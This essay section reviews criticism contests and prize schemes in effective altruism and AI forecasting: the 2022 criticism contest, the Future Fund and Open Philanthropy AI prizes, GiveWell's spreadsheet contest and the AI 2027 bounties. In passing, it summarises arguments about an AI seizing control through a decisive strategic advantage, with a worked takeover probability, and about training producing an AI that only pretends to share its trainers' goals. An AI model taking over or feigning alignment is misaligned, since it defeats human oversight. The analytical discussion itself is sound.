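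The organisers gave out $120,000, an average of about $350 per entry, so someone who spent a week on a critique could expect to earn less than $10 an hour. Many entrants must have wanted something besides the money, such as an audience.

### What won

The $120,000 went to 31 entries, about one in eleven. Nobody won the extra $100,000. By main target, the winners were as follows:

| Main target | Entries | Prize money |
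|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 9 | $32,000 |
| The work of a particular organisation | 8 | $39,000 |
| Community life, or the movement as a whole | 9 | $17,000 |
| AI risk | 2 | $25,000 |
| Other analyses, such as climate change | 3 | $7,000 |

Some entries could go in more than one row of the table. Alex Bates received $25,000 for two related pieces, and the table splits this into $20,000 for a review of the charity evaluator GiveWell and $5,000 for a companion piece on methods.

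Of the eight entries about organisations, three examined GiveWell's calculations and two examined Open Philanthropy. One of the two on Open Philanthropy, by Nuño Sempere, estimated that $200 million in grants for criminal justice reform had done less good than the organisation's grants in global health. The other three entries dealt with CEA, Animal Charity Evaluators and an organisation left unnamed because the critique was private. GiveWell may have attracted the most entries because it publishes its models. The organisers remarked that clear reasoning makes a project easier to criticise, so a contest can produce the most criticism of the groups that are already the most open.

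Another ten winners challenged a belief on which many of the movement's priorities depend. Lukas Gloor, for example, won $20,000 for a theory of ethics under which people needn't do as much good as possible. David Thorstad won $1,000 for an argument with direct consequences for AI safety. If humanity has a 20 percent chance of dying out in every century, and each century it survives is worth one unit, the expected value of the future is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on, which adds up to 4. Removing all of the risk in this century but none in later ones would raise the total to 5, a gain of one unit, or the value of a single century. If the risk were 1 percent per century, doing the same would raise the total from 99 to 100, also a gain of one. Under these assumptions, people can justify giving existential risk overwhelming priority only if they believe the danger will soon fall and stay low.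 The judges complained that Thorstad hadn't discussed the reasons for believing this. They liked a reader's comment that did, and gave the commenter $1,000 too.

By this count, 18 of the 31 winners challenged either a central belief or a particular organisation, and they received $95,000 of the $120,000. Others have read the list less favourably. In a LessWrong essay, Bob Jacobs wrote that the prizes look at first like strong evidence that the movement rewards criticism, but that looking at who won and who lost complicates the picture. His totals of 341 entries, 31 winners and $120,000 match the official results. In *How democratic is effective altruism really*, a forum discussion of Jacobs's essay, one commenter counted only four winners that really criticised effective altruism.

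The commenter worked from the organisers' summaries and was looking for criticism that a sceptical outsider would make or that might lead a member to consider leaving. This standard excludes most of the philosophical entries and all the entries about organisations. The standard is a fair definition of criticism of the movement, but it is too narrow for judging whether the contest produced disagreement that mattered. Thorstad's argument wouldn't make many people leave, but if it is right, it removes one of the main reasons for putting existential risk first.

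The losing entries give Jacobs some support. One judge thought an entry on demographics and power in the movement should have won at least $5,000, but it won nothing. But the judges weren't avoiding the subject of power altogether, since the winners included Jan Kulveit's list of ways money can make things worse. Some readers of Jacobs's essay also complained that it gave only one side of a familiar argument.

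### Two entries on AI

The larger of the two prizes for work on AI risk went to Jennifer Lin, who received $20,000 for reviewing a well-known forecast by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when transformative AI would arrive by using "biological anchors", which are comparisons with brains and evolution. The method goes roughly like this:

1. Estimate how much computing it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. One estimate starts from a neural network about as powerful as a human brain. A much higher one starts from the computing that evolution used, in effect, to produce human brains.
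2. Estimate how fast algorithms will improve, computing will get cheaper and budgets will grow.
3. Find the year in which somebody could afford enough computing.

The evolution estimate is a kind of upper limit. Evolution produced intelligence without understanding it, so a computer search of the same size should be able to do the same.

Lin doubted that the kinds of AI model available in 2022 would become generally intelligent just by using more computing power. She also argued that evolution sets an upper limit only if programmers can define a range of algorithms that contains a suitable one and that a computer can search efficiently. Nobody knew how to do that.

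Suppose a forecaster is sure that as much computing as evolution used will be affordable by 2100. If that amount is certain to be enough, transformative AI by 2100 is certain too. But if there is only a 60 percent chance that anybody could set up the search, the argument from evolution supports a probability of at most 60 percent, and a higher estimate needs a different argument.

A commenter replied that engineers wouldn't copy evolution literally and could search far faster by skipping everything unrelated to intelligence. That is true if they know what to skip, but Lin's point was that they don't yet know how to design such a search.

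Another part of the review was weaker. Lin discussed the universal approximation theorem, which says that a large enough simple network can approximate any continuous function as closely as you like. The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. The commenter objected that modern AI uses other kinds of network. Lin replied that the discussion was only an example of how someone might investigate whether those would fail, not a proof that they would. Another reader then searched Cotra's report for the theorem and couldn't find it, so Lin may have been answering an argument that Cotra hadn't made.

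The judges praised Lin for challenging central assumptions, but wished she had done more to help people who have to make decisions without a fully supported forecast. That complaint was slightly unfair, because it is useful to learn that an upper limit has little support, even without a replacement. One judge said afterwards that the review had made them less convinced that the evolution estimate could help predict whether transformative AI would arrive by 2100. AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected, which makes Lin's doubt about the models of 2022 look weaker. Her objection about evolution still stands, since progress by other routes doesn't show that a blind search would have worked.

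James Fodor's entry, which won no prize, criticised how three recent posts, by Cotra, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, argue that a very capable AI could seize control of the world's resources. To do so, the AI would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that people couldn't stop it from achieving its goals. The total risk can depend heavily on how likely an attempt is to succeed. With a 20 percent chance that an AI will try to take over, the risk of a takeover is 18 percent if nine attempts in ten would succeed, and 2 percent if only one in ten would.

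Fodor wrote that he had planned a fuller critique but ran short of time, which may have counted against him. One judge later recommended the entry, saying that the reasoning in takeover stories had often seemed "way too quick and subjective." This judge already shared Fodor's scepticism, so the praise isn't evidence that Fodor changed anyone's mind. It is hard to find a published forecast or a grant that changed because of either Lin or Fodor.

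Haydn Belfield won the other AI prize, of $5,000, for an essay that used the lives of the physicist Leo Szilárd and the nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg to warn that well-meaning people can wrongly convince themselves they are in an arms race. A judge who read 170 entries had worried about an apparent information cascade among people concerned with AI risk, and in *What I learned from the criticism contest* welcomed Belfield's essay as a way to make people think.

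### Whether the rules discouraged deep criticism

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz entered a critique of the contest itself, *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* (2022). He was glad that the contest existed and that the prizes were large. But he thought the movement wanted criticism of its tactics, and to some extent its strategy, only from people who accepted its framework. He listed 21 assumptions he thought the contest made, such as utilitarianism, the importance of measuring things and handing out money through grant applications, and strongly disagreed with 13.

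Mowshowitz based much of his case on a close reading of the seven virtues. Most of the explanation of "critical" is reassurance that an author needn't disagree with the work under review. He took this to mean that the organisers would happily pay for something that looked like an assessment and ended in approval. He would instead have asked for pieces that challenge an important theory or practice.

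He objected even more to "constructive". Bosses often silence bad news, he argued, by telling people not to raise a problem unless they have a solution. A red team's job is to find where a plan is likely to fail, and fixing the plan is a separate job. The organisers had said it was fine to point out a problem without offering a solution, but he expected readers to infer that they shouldn't. He didn't think the organisers had intended any of this.

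If only negative findings could win, entrants would have a motive to exaggerate the faults they found. This is a good reason for the wording of "critical", and Mowshowitz partly accepts it. The organisers also said they didn't want the contest to be a performance of open-mindedness. They avoided vetoes because an entry that satisfies everyone is unlikely to be controversial.

Mowshowitz feared that the "constructive" criterion would count against the deepest critiques, and the judges' published comments allow a partial test. The judges faulted at least seven of the winners for offering vague recommendations, no alternative or little that anyone could act on. Five of those seven, including Lin's review and Mowshowitz's own essay, were among the ten that challenged a central belief. One judge suspected that entries made clear recommendations less often the more they questioned the movement's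 foundations, because doing both takes so much work. The criterion probably did count against the deepest critiques, but it didn't exclude them, since all seven won something.

Mowshowitz's claim that the rules would put people off writing is harder to check, because it concerns essays that were never written. One person later said they had wanted to submit a fundamental critique but weren't sure it would be welcome, and cited Mowshowitz. They also found the task overwhelming. His warning may have discouraged some of the criticism he wanted.

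The judges gave him $1,000, although many of them disagreed with his claims. He later called the essay "largely a failed experiment" and thought that winning a lesser prize had, in a sense, proved his point. The prize is weak evidence for that, because winning nothing would have seemed to prove it too.

One judge, a self-described leftist who rejects consequentialism, basically agreed with Mowshowitz's criticisms but still thought the contest had been worthwhile. Initially sceptical, the judge was pleasantly surprised by the philosophical entries but wished for well-informed criticism from the political left. The movement's loudest online critics had stayed away, perhaps because people who want a movement to disappear have no reason to improve it. The judge liked an idea from Michael Nielsen, another prize-winner, for a second panel of people strongly opposed to effective altruism. Comparing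 the two panels' choices would have shown how much the insiders' assumptions affected the results.

Scott Alexander argued in a reply to Mowshowitz that the movement finds deep criticism easier to accept than specific criticism. A commenter on *I'm less approving of the EA community now than before the FTX collapse* likewise expected that accusing a particular person of a conflict of interest would get a much worse reception than complaining about such conflicts in general.

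### The entry about Sam Bankman-Fried's money

On 31 August 2022, the day before the contest deadline, a pseudonymous writer with no ties to the movement published *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest*. The writer argued that relying on Bankman-Fried's money gave effective altruists a motive to protect his reputation and to avoid criticising him or cryptocurrency, perhaps without noticing. The main example was 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that had presented him as a role model. Its profile of him cited his donations to the movement as a reason to admire him, not as a conflict of interest.

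The writer warned that a legal or ethical scandal involving Bankman-Fried would inevitably damage the movement. The movement's only safeguards seemed to be open debate on its forum and invitations to criticise it, which the writer considered far from enough. The writer wanted effective altruists to disclose such conflicts of interest, study how they arise and decide how much independence they were willing to give up for more funding. The writer also admitted to a conflict of interest, since anyone who hoped to win had a reason not to antagonise the jury.

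The essay won no prize. A judge later listed it, with some hesitation, among the entries worth reading. The judge disagreed with parts of it but thought it pointed to an important risk in depending on so few donors. A commenter on the results asked whether some of Bankman-Fried's wealth came from fees on scams and money laundering, and why nobody seemed curious. Somebody replied with a link to the essay. The commenter later said they had deleted a harsher follow-up, which had drawn many downvotes, out of "a bit of cowardice".

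Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, collapsed in November, about ten weeks after *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest* appeared. One reader of Mowshowitz's essay wrote that the contest had done nothing to stop the catastrophe and that the one person who had hinted at the problem was ignored. "Ignored" is too strong, given the judge's recommendation. The conflicts-of-interest essay also didn't forecast the fraud, as one of its readers pointed out after the collapse.

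With 341 entries, some were bound to look prophetic. If each had a 1 percent chance of dramatic confirmation within a few months, there was about a 97 percent chance that at least one would get it. A prize would probably have come too late to change much. People had also warned the movement's leaders about Bankman-Fried's dishonesty several times in 2018 and 2019, according to Longterm Wiki's *Time Article Discussion*, a summary of the forum's debate about a Time magazine report. An essay contest does little good if the people with the most damaging information share it with leaders privately and the leaders don't act on it.

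The essay's argument didn't depend on fraud, however. The writer said the unchecked incentives were a problem whether or not they had yet affected anyone's judgement, and that was as true in August as in November. The argument concerned the man whose money paid for the prizes, and the judges ranked it below entries they described as vague or unoriginal. Given what the judges knew at the time, it deserved at least an honourable mention.

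One reader who replied to the essay was less worried, because every source of money creates some conflict of interest. Ten large donors from ten industries would each have interests to protect, and a charity that depends on thousands of small donors is tempted to do what looks good. This is a reason to prefer several donors to one, but it doesn't excuse failing to disclose the conflict. Another reader applied the essay's argument to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the movement's other major donor.

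### What changed afterwards

The contest gave critics plenty of opportunity to speak. Anonymity seems to have helped, since the winning critiques of CEA, Animal Charity Evaluators and the movement's hiring all came from accounts with "anonymous" in the name. The use of these accounts also suggests that some people still thought it risky to criticise an organisation openly, even when the movement was paying them to do it.

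The judges engaged well with the winning entries but poorly with most others. They published what they liked and disliked about nearly every winner, often in detail. They didn't plan to contact the other entrants, and they didn't publish a full list of finalists because they hadn't checked those entries carefully enough. After FTX failed, one reader spent a long time trying to find the conflict-of-interest essay again.

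Some criticisms were accepted, mainly narrow ones. Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant argued that GiveWell hadn't properly accounted for the possibility that the benefits of deworming children fade over time. GiveWell agreed that doing so would lower its estimate, and said that making the correction earlier would have redirected between $2 million and $8 million in grants. It later ran its own contest. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who had criticised the movement for neglecting the health risks of vegan diets, obtained a grant to test vegans for deficiencies. In *What I learned from the criticism contest*, a judge who had been vegan for ten years reported being persuaded that the movement had given people poor advice.

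That judge thinks fundamental criticism works too slowly for a contest to detect. It shifts a reader's attention slightly, and after about three years the reader has changed but no longer remembers why. The judge's example is a 2012 debate between staff of 80,000 Hours and some socialists who wanted political change instead of individual giving. The movement later moved towards the socialists' position. A reader commenting on the announcement by Vaintrob and colleagues asked why effective altruists had never acknowledged this. Another commenter answered that a movement isn't an agent, so nobody decides to change it and nobody is responsible for giving credit.

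This may well describe how people change their minds, but it makes the contest hard to fault. If its best effects take years and can't be traced, a contest that achieved nothing would look the same as one that worked. The judge also noticed that many entries repeated points critics had been making since 2011. That could mean that effective altruists don't listen, or that critics don't read the replies. The judge announced plans for an "EA Bug Tracker" to help distinguish these explanations and keep valid criticisms from being forgotten.

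The organisers arranged a follow-up for one entry. Sempere had sent his private critique directly to the organisation concerned, and the organisers encouraged him to report within 12 months on how it had responded, or to publish the critique if it hadn't dealt with his main claims. They could have asked the same of every winner who criticised an organisation, with almost no extra work.

Two weeks after the deadline, an entrant using the name AnonymousEAForumAccount suggested a review of the contest, in which the largest organisations would say whether they had changed their views and authors would say whether anyone had dealt with their concerns. Without one, the entrant wrote, the contest might look like "kabuki theater with hindsight". The same account later won $5,000 for a critique of CEA that complained, among other things, that CEA too rarely evaluated its own projects. A published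 review of the contest by its organisers is hard to find.

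## Prizes for changing a funder's mind

A critique of GiveWell could win $20,000 in the 2022 criticism contest, but it would have no effect unless someone at GiveWell acted on it. When a funder runs the contest itself, the people who judge the criticism also control the grants. GiveWell and two AI safety funders all tried this within about a year. *AI 2027* did something similar on a smaller scale by paying people who found mistakes in its model.

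### The Future Fund's thresholds

In September 2022 the Future Fund published three probabilities about AI and offered large prizes for persuading it to change them. It expected to spend hundreds of millions of dollars based on these judgements and thought outsiders hadn't examined them enough. It defined AGI, roughly, as AI that could replace any worker for $25 an hour or less.

| Claim | Fund's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
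|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, losing control of it will destroy humanity or most of its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

The fund also offered $200,000 for a new standard work on any of these questions, and another $200,000 for the best critique of its position, even if the probabilities did not change. It promised at least six awards, the smallest of them $15,000.

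The thresholds slightly favored optimists, because an argument of a given strength was more likely to win a prize if it made the fund less worried. Moving the first probability from 15 to 35 percent means tripling the odds of catastrophe, while moving it to 7 percent means dividing them by 2.3. For the $1.5 million prize, a pessimist had to multiply the odds by 17, while an optimist had to divide them by less than 6.

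Because the fund published the figures in advance, critics knew what they were arguing against, and it was harder for the fund to claim later that it had agreed with them all along. But the probabilities were Nick Beckstead's own, and he noted that they didn't necessarily represent the views of his colleagues or the donors. His 20 percent probability of AGI by 2043 blended several intuitive models, so a critic who refuted one of them couldn't have worked out how far the estimate should fall.

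The fund also chose the winners. It conceded that entrants might doubt whether people who had already spent tens of millions of dollars in this area would admit to a mistake. As a check, a panel of superforecasters would review some of the popular or nominated entries, and its judgment could earn an overlooked entrant $200,000 in each of the three categories. This would have paid the critic without necessarily persuading Beckstead.

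The fund didn't plan to read every entry or to explain why it had passed one over. Beckstead expected a winning argument to attract praise, or a recommendation from someone the fund trusted, before his team studied it closely. A critic would therefore have had to persuade part of the community first, and an argument the community disliked might never have reached him.

Readers of the Future Fund's announcement found other gaps. The fund had named three ways it could be wrong: AI might be a sideshow, it might deserve even more attention, or the fund might be working on the wrong aspects of it. One reader pointed out that nobody could win by proving the last of these. The same reader thought it would be much easier to change the fund's estimate of the cost of solving alignment by a factor of ten than to cut its risk estimate by as much, though either would matter equally to a grant-maker. Beckstead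 replied that for a first experiment the fund had wanted something it could judge "relatively cleanly". Another reader worried that entrants would attack arguments nobody at the fund held, and that the fund would then take the lack of a winner as evidence that it was right.

FTX went bankrupt in November, before the contest's 23 December deadline, so nobody found out whether the prizes would change the funder's mind. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead, writing in a personal capacity, told entrants that the prizes would very probably never be paid. He suggested they save their work for a contest that Open Philanthropy was planning.

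### Open Philanthropy's six essays

Open Philanthropy (2023) called its AI Worldviews Contest the "spiritual successor" to the Future Fund's. It kept two of the three questions, on AGI by 2043 and on catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070, but dropped the thresholds. It would divide $225,000 among six essays, however much or little they changed anyone's probabilities. The winners, out of 135 submissions, appear in Schukraft (2023), *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*:

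| Winner | Prize | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | $50,000 | People who expected AGI soon would save less, because they would expect to be rich or dead. Real interest rates would then be high, and they aren't, so markets don't expect AGI within 30 years. |
| Quintin Pope | $50,000 | Human abilities took off once people could pass on what they had learned. AI training has no similar barrier to break, so evolution is no evidence that AI will suddenly outgrow its alignment. |
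| David Wheaton | $37,500 | Ordinary training has less than a 1 percent chance of producing an AI that only pretends to share its trainers' goals. |
| Zach Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | Estimates of the risk should start from how often comparable things have happened. |
| Michael Cohen | $25,000 | An AI that learns by imitating people probably won't wipe them out. |
| Alex Bates | $25,000 | Once a forecaster allows for uncertainty about each step towards catastrophe, most of the possible worlds turn out to be fairly safe. |

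Bates, who had also won prizes in the criticism contest, wrote his essay for the Future Fund. The forum's list of entries, *Future Fund Worldview Prize*, dates it to October 2022.

His argument shows how hard it can be to say whether an essay should change a probability. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong, and the chance of each is equally likely to be 10 percent or 90 percent. The average chance for each is 50 percent, so the overall risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. But in half of the possible combinations, at least two of the three chances are 10 percent, and the risk is below 1 percent. It reaches 73 percent only when all three are 90 percent. Knowing this is useful, because research that showed which combination is the real one would be very valuable. But the overall probability is still 12.5 percent, so under the Future Fund's rules an entrant who had shown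 only this would not have changed it.

All six essays pointed towards later AGI or less danger, which is some evidence that a worried funder was willing to reward people who disagreed with it. Open Philanthropy gave another $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the 2022 tournament, calling the results the best recent challenge to its views on AI. It hadn't funded the tournament, but it had since recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute.

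The contest's effect on Open Philanthropy's own views is less clear. Schukraft wrote that the judges didn't endorse everything in the winning essays, had sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected, and could imagine another panel picking different winners. These caveats are sensible, but the contest was meant to find considerations that could influence the funder, and the announcement doesn't report any probability or grant that changed. It also doesn't explain what the judges found persuasive in each essay, so an outsider can't tell which arguments they accepted. If the essay on interest rates had led the funder to expect advanced AI later, the funder might well regret that change, given how fast AI has moved since. The change would still have been easier to learn from if the funder had published its forecasts from before and after.

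### GiveWell's spreadsheets

GiveWell's Change Our Mind Contest was not about AI, but it is much easier to follow. GiveWell ranks charities partly by how much good they do per dollar, and it publishes the spreadsheets behind its estimates. In September 2022, GiveWell (2022) asked for critiques of these estimates and promised to name the winners by 15 December. Each entry had to propose a change that could make a material difference to the result.

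GiveWell's own staff chose the winners, and GiveWell paid for all 49 qualifying entries: $20,000 each for two first prizes, $5,000 each for eight honourable mentions and $500 each for the other 39. The average was about $2,000 per entry, compared with $350 in the criticism contest. A researcher then went through all 49, found 100 separate suggestions and recorded whether GiveWell planned to do more work on each and how urgent it was. This is close to the "bug tracker" that a judge of the criticism contest had wanted for the whole movement.

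One of the first prizes went to Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present, who examined the estimates for programmes that treat drinking water with chlorine. GiveWell answered them point by point:

| Suggestion | GiveWell's first response |
|---|---|
| Include a 2021 study it had left out | No. The study's results seemed implausible and would have changed the average a great deal. |
| Replace a cap on implausibly large effects with a formal statistical method | Would consider it |
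| Revise the ages of the people saved and the medical costs avoided | Kept the ages, and already had a better method for the costs |
| Discount future benefits and costs | Had overlooked the benefits, but was doubtful about the costs |
| Update the costs of one type of programme | Agreed that its figures were very rough |
| Check a calculation about other funders | Probably an error, with a small effect |

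GiveWell expected all this to change its estimate for one programme, Dispensers for Safe Water, by very roughly 5 to 10 percent. It thought the contest as a whole might shift money between programmes but probably wouldn't change its list of recommended charities. Even small corrections are worth a lot to a large funder. *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, calls such contests "obviously a fantastic idea" for this reason. The prizes came to $119,500, including $20,000 that GiveWell paid for an earlier critique. A funder that gives away $50 million would recover that by doing only 0.24 percent more good with the money.

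Three researchers at the Happier Lives Institute had published the earlier critique, on deworming, before GiveWell offered any prize. Of all the critiques, its effect is the easiest to trace. In December 2022 GiveWell guessed that allowing for the benefits to fade over time would cut its estimates by 10 to 30 percent. The following April, GiveWell (2023) recorded in its public log that it had made the change because of the institute's criticism, and that this cut its estimates by 10 to 12 percent. Alex Cohen explained the reasoning in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay* and again credited the institute. GiveWell's overall opinion of deworming stayed much the same.

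Even here, critics can get too much credit for changes that came after the contest. Several entrants thought GiveWell had miscalculated the deaths that mosquito nets prevent, but GiveWell already knew that this part of the spreadsheet was badly built and had drafted a replacement. In June 2023 it made a set of revisions that included new mortality calculations and raised the estimates for nets by 4 to 27 percent.

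The other first prize went to Noah Haber for a more fundamental criticism, about the optimizer's curse. Suppose one programme is certainly worth 10 units per dollar. Another is really worth 8, but the evidence is so noisy that its estimate is equally likely to be 4 or 12. A funder who always picks the higher estimate will choose the worse programme half the time, expecting 12 units per dollar but getting 8. Haber wanted GiveWell to simulate the range of possible values for each programme and rank programmes by a cautiously low percentile, such as the 20th.

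GiveWell's full reply, *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, came a year later, in December 2023. GiveWell agreed to show ranges more often. In a sample calculation, mosquito nets in Uganda were 18 times as good as giving people cash, with a range from 7 to 27 times. GiveWell also found that its estimates for nets differed between countries largely because of data about insecticide resistance, which it had trusted too much and which were probably mostly noise. But it rejected Haber's ranking rule because it already marks down weak evidence before entering it in its models, so a further penalty would count the same doubt twice. For deworming, for example, it cuts the measured effect on income by 87 percent. It didn't expect its grants to change much.

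This is a good answer and may be right, but Tanae Rao, who had shared an honourable mention for an entry on the same subject, continued to argue for the fuller approach in *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*. GiveWell was also slow to add the ranges it had agreed to. When a forum user later asked about them, Cohen replied that GiveWell still hadn't added them to its overall estimates and should, and thanked the user for the nudge.

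### Paying for mistakes in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* backed up its scenario with a computer model of when AI companies would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task their best engineers can, but much faster and more cheaply. It offered bounties to people who found problems with the model. In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist, took up the offer with an article almost as long as *AI 2027*'s own explanation of the model.

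Much of titotal (2025), *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, concerns how fast AI's "time horizon" grows, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that it can usually complete. The model started at 15 minutes and, in one version, had the horizon double after 4.5 months, with every later doubling taking 10 percent less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

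4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

So the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, wherever it starts. A Reddit user had tried starting the full simulation at 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter than the original horizon. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, though the median moved to 2035. titotal accepted that a curve like this could be a fair approximation over a short period, but thought it needed much better evidence than the authors had given. The authors had also treated the 10 percent figure as certain, without explaining where it came from.

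Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, checked the article for factual errors before it came out and agreed to drop one of the arguments it attacked. In his first public reply, on behalf of himself and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, he awarded titotal $500 but said the criticisms weren't strong enough to move their overall median significantly. He later edited the reply to say that they might be.

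According to *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, published in December, corrections to the model moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 percent. Titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, prompted most of the corrections, and the authors added a few small ones themselves. Fixing a single bug that titotal had found accounted for about 9 of the 27 months. Titotal and Johnson received $500 each. The Future Fund would have paid $500,000 for a shift from 20 to 10 percent, which divides the odds by 2.25, while the shift from 55 to 30 percent divides them by almost three.

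Lifland's own forecast changed along with the model's output. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, he says his median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033 because of corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. Events then shortened the forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and a later update from the project made the group's timelines slightly shorter again. Fixing the bug was still right, whichever way the dates moved afterwards.

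The authors conceded very little about the shape of the curve. They now think they should have given accelerating growth more weight. They argue that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. This is a reason to expect some acceleration, but it doesn't favour their particular curve, which is what titotal had criticised. They do agree that many different curves fit the past data.

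Some of the argument was about manners. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz was grateful for the substance of titotal's critique but wished titotal had left the word "bad" out of the title. The AI 2027 team gave a section of their reply to whether the model deserved that word. They also ran a contest for rival scenarios, which titotal entered. Unlike a bounty, a rival scenario gives readers another set of assumptions to compare, much as dialectical inquiry is supposed to.

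### Why correctable errors get the money

Four schemes are too few to separate the effects of their rules, but the results fall into a pattern.

| Scheme | What critics could attack | Who decided | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund | Three probabilities | The fund, with superforecasters as a check | None, because the fund closed |
| Open Philanthropy | Two probabilities | Its own panel | None when it announced the winners |
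| GiveWell | Published spreadsheets | GiveWell | Deworming estimates cut by 10–12%; 5–10% change expected for water dispensers |
| *AI 2027* | A published model and its code | The model's authors | Median date 27 months later |

Giving critics a specific target seems to matter most. GiveWell and *AI 2027* had published every step of their calculations, so a critic could point to a faulty step and anyone could see how much correcting it changed the answer. Stating a prior position also helps, but a probability alone isn't enough, because it shows whether somebody's mind has changed without giving critics any reasoning to challenge.

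Neither GiveWell nor *AI 2027* had independent judges, which is a little surprising. Perhaps they didn't need them, because it is embarrassing to deny an arithmetic error that every reader can check. Independence should matter more when the dispute is about judgement, and the Future Fund's superforecasters would have been a test of that. Nobody had a firm duty to reply, but GiveWell and *AI 2027* replied in detail anyway. Because they gave their reasons in writing, Rao and titotal's readers can still argue with them.

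But these features also determine which kind of criticism succeeds. GiveWell accepted corrections to its water estimates more readily than a new rule for ranking charities. *AI 2027* fixed the bug and kept the curve. The Future Fund chose questions it could judge clearly, which left out the possibility that it was working on the wrong problem. The deeper objections may have been worse, but nobody can check them by rerunning a spreadsheet. GiveWell admits it will probably never know whether Haber's approach is better than its own, because it would have to compare both with true values it can't observe.

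A critic who wants to be paid should therefore look for bugs. Titotal's long article and a much shorter note about one faulty line of code could both have earned $500. Funders can counter this incentive by also rewarding good objections that they don't accept, as Open Philanthropy's judges did and as the Future Fund would have done with its $200,000 for the best critique. But a funder can then pay its critics generously without changing what it does. It would help if the judges also had to publish why they rejected an argument they had thought worth $50,000. GiveWell did this in one paragraph for the 2021 water study.

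## What dissent costs the dissenter

A $500 bounty won't persuade people to speak up if they think they could lose their jobs for it. Gooen (2023), in *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA*, asks whether an honest criticism is worth even a 3 percent chance that a seemingly nice manager will resent it. For someone earning $80,000 a year, a 3 percent chance of losing their job is an expected loss of $2,400 in the first year, while the 2022 criticism contest paid an average of about $350 per entry.

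Better methods of argument hardly change this sum, because the critic still depends on the same employer, friends and funder afterwards.

### Few funders and close friends

A critic's risk of losing all support depends on how many funders there are and whether they think alike. Suppose each funder has a 3 percent chance of taking lasting offence. If one funder supports the whole field, the critic has a 3 percent chance of losing all support. With three funders who decide independently, the chance that all three take offence is 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.03, or about 1 in 37,000. But if the three share friends and opinions, the chance could be close to 3 percent.

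AI safety seems closer to the last case. Transformer reported in a 2025 article on the field's insularity that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. Government agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so most organisations in the field rely on private donors, who very often have strong ties to effective altruism. These donors also fund many of the programmes that train new researchers.

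Safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area also commonly have friends, partners and former colleagues at AI companies. The testing organisation METR has hired people from those companies and from Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled these conflicts in good faith, and academics also tend to date one another. The $205 million is one funder's total, not a share of the field's income, so it doesn't show exactly how dependent researchers are. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. That funding could have softened the article, but it also paid for coverage that is awkward for the funder.

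Anthropic could soon become effective altruism's second large source of money. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, expects the company's stock-market listing to bring the movement billions of dollars. The movement would then depend less on one foundation, but many of its donors would owe their wealth to an AI company. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement is already too close to such companies. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) complains that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. All three are opinion pieces by opponents, but new donors don't protect critics if the donors have an interest in what the critics say.

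Employees of AI companies face a more direct obstacle. A former OpenAI employee, who spoke to Transformer anonymously for fear of retaliation, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, legal and communications staff who reviewed research before publication. Most of their comments were about how a paper would look, not whether it was right. Researchers who doubted they could publish a result had little reason to start the project.

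Gooen, who works on evaluating longtermist projects, thinks criticism is easier in global health. GiveWell's founders weren't friends with the people who ran the charities they assessed, whereas anyone who evaluates a longtermist organisation is likely to meet its staff at the next conference. He has made grants himself and knows many of the funders, but they still make him nervous. He writes that for people who know them less well, upsetting one "can feel like a lifetime ban". A frequent critic of the movement replied that many people privately find longtermism implausible and sensibly conclude that they shouldn't say so. The critic suspects that leaders don't notice, because the colleagues who feel safe disagreeing with them mostly share their basic views.

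A comment on *Select challenges with criticism and evaluation around EA* says that "short timelines", the belief that powerful AI will arrive soon, has become a way to show that one is "hardcore and dedicated". The belief may still be right, as the record of forecasts suggests, but a newcomer who doubted it would have to worry about looking uncommitted as well as mistaken.

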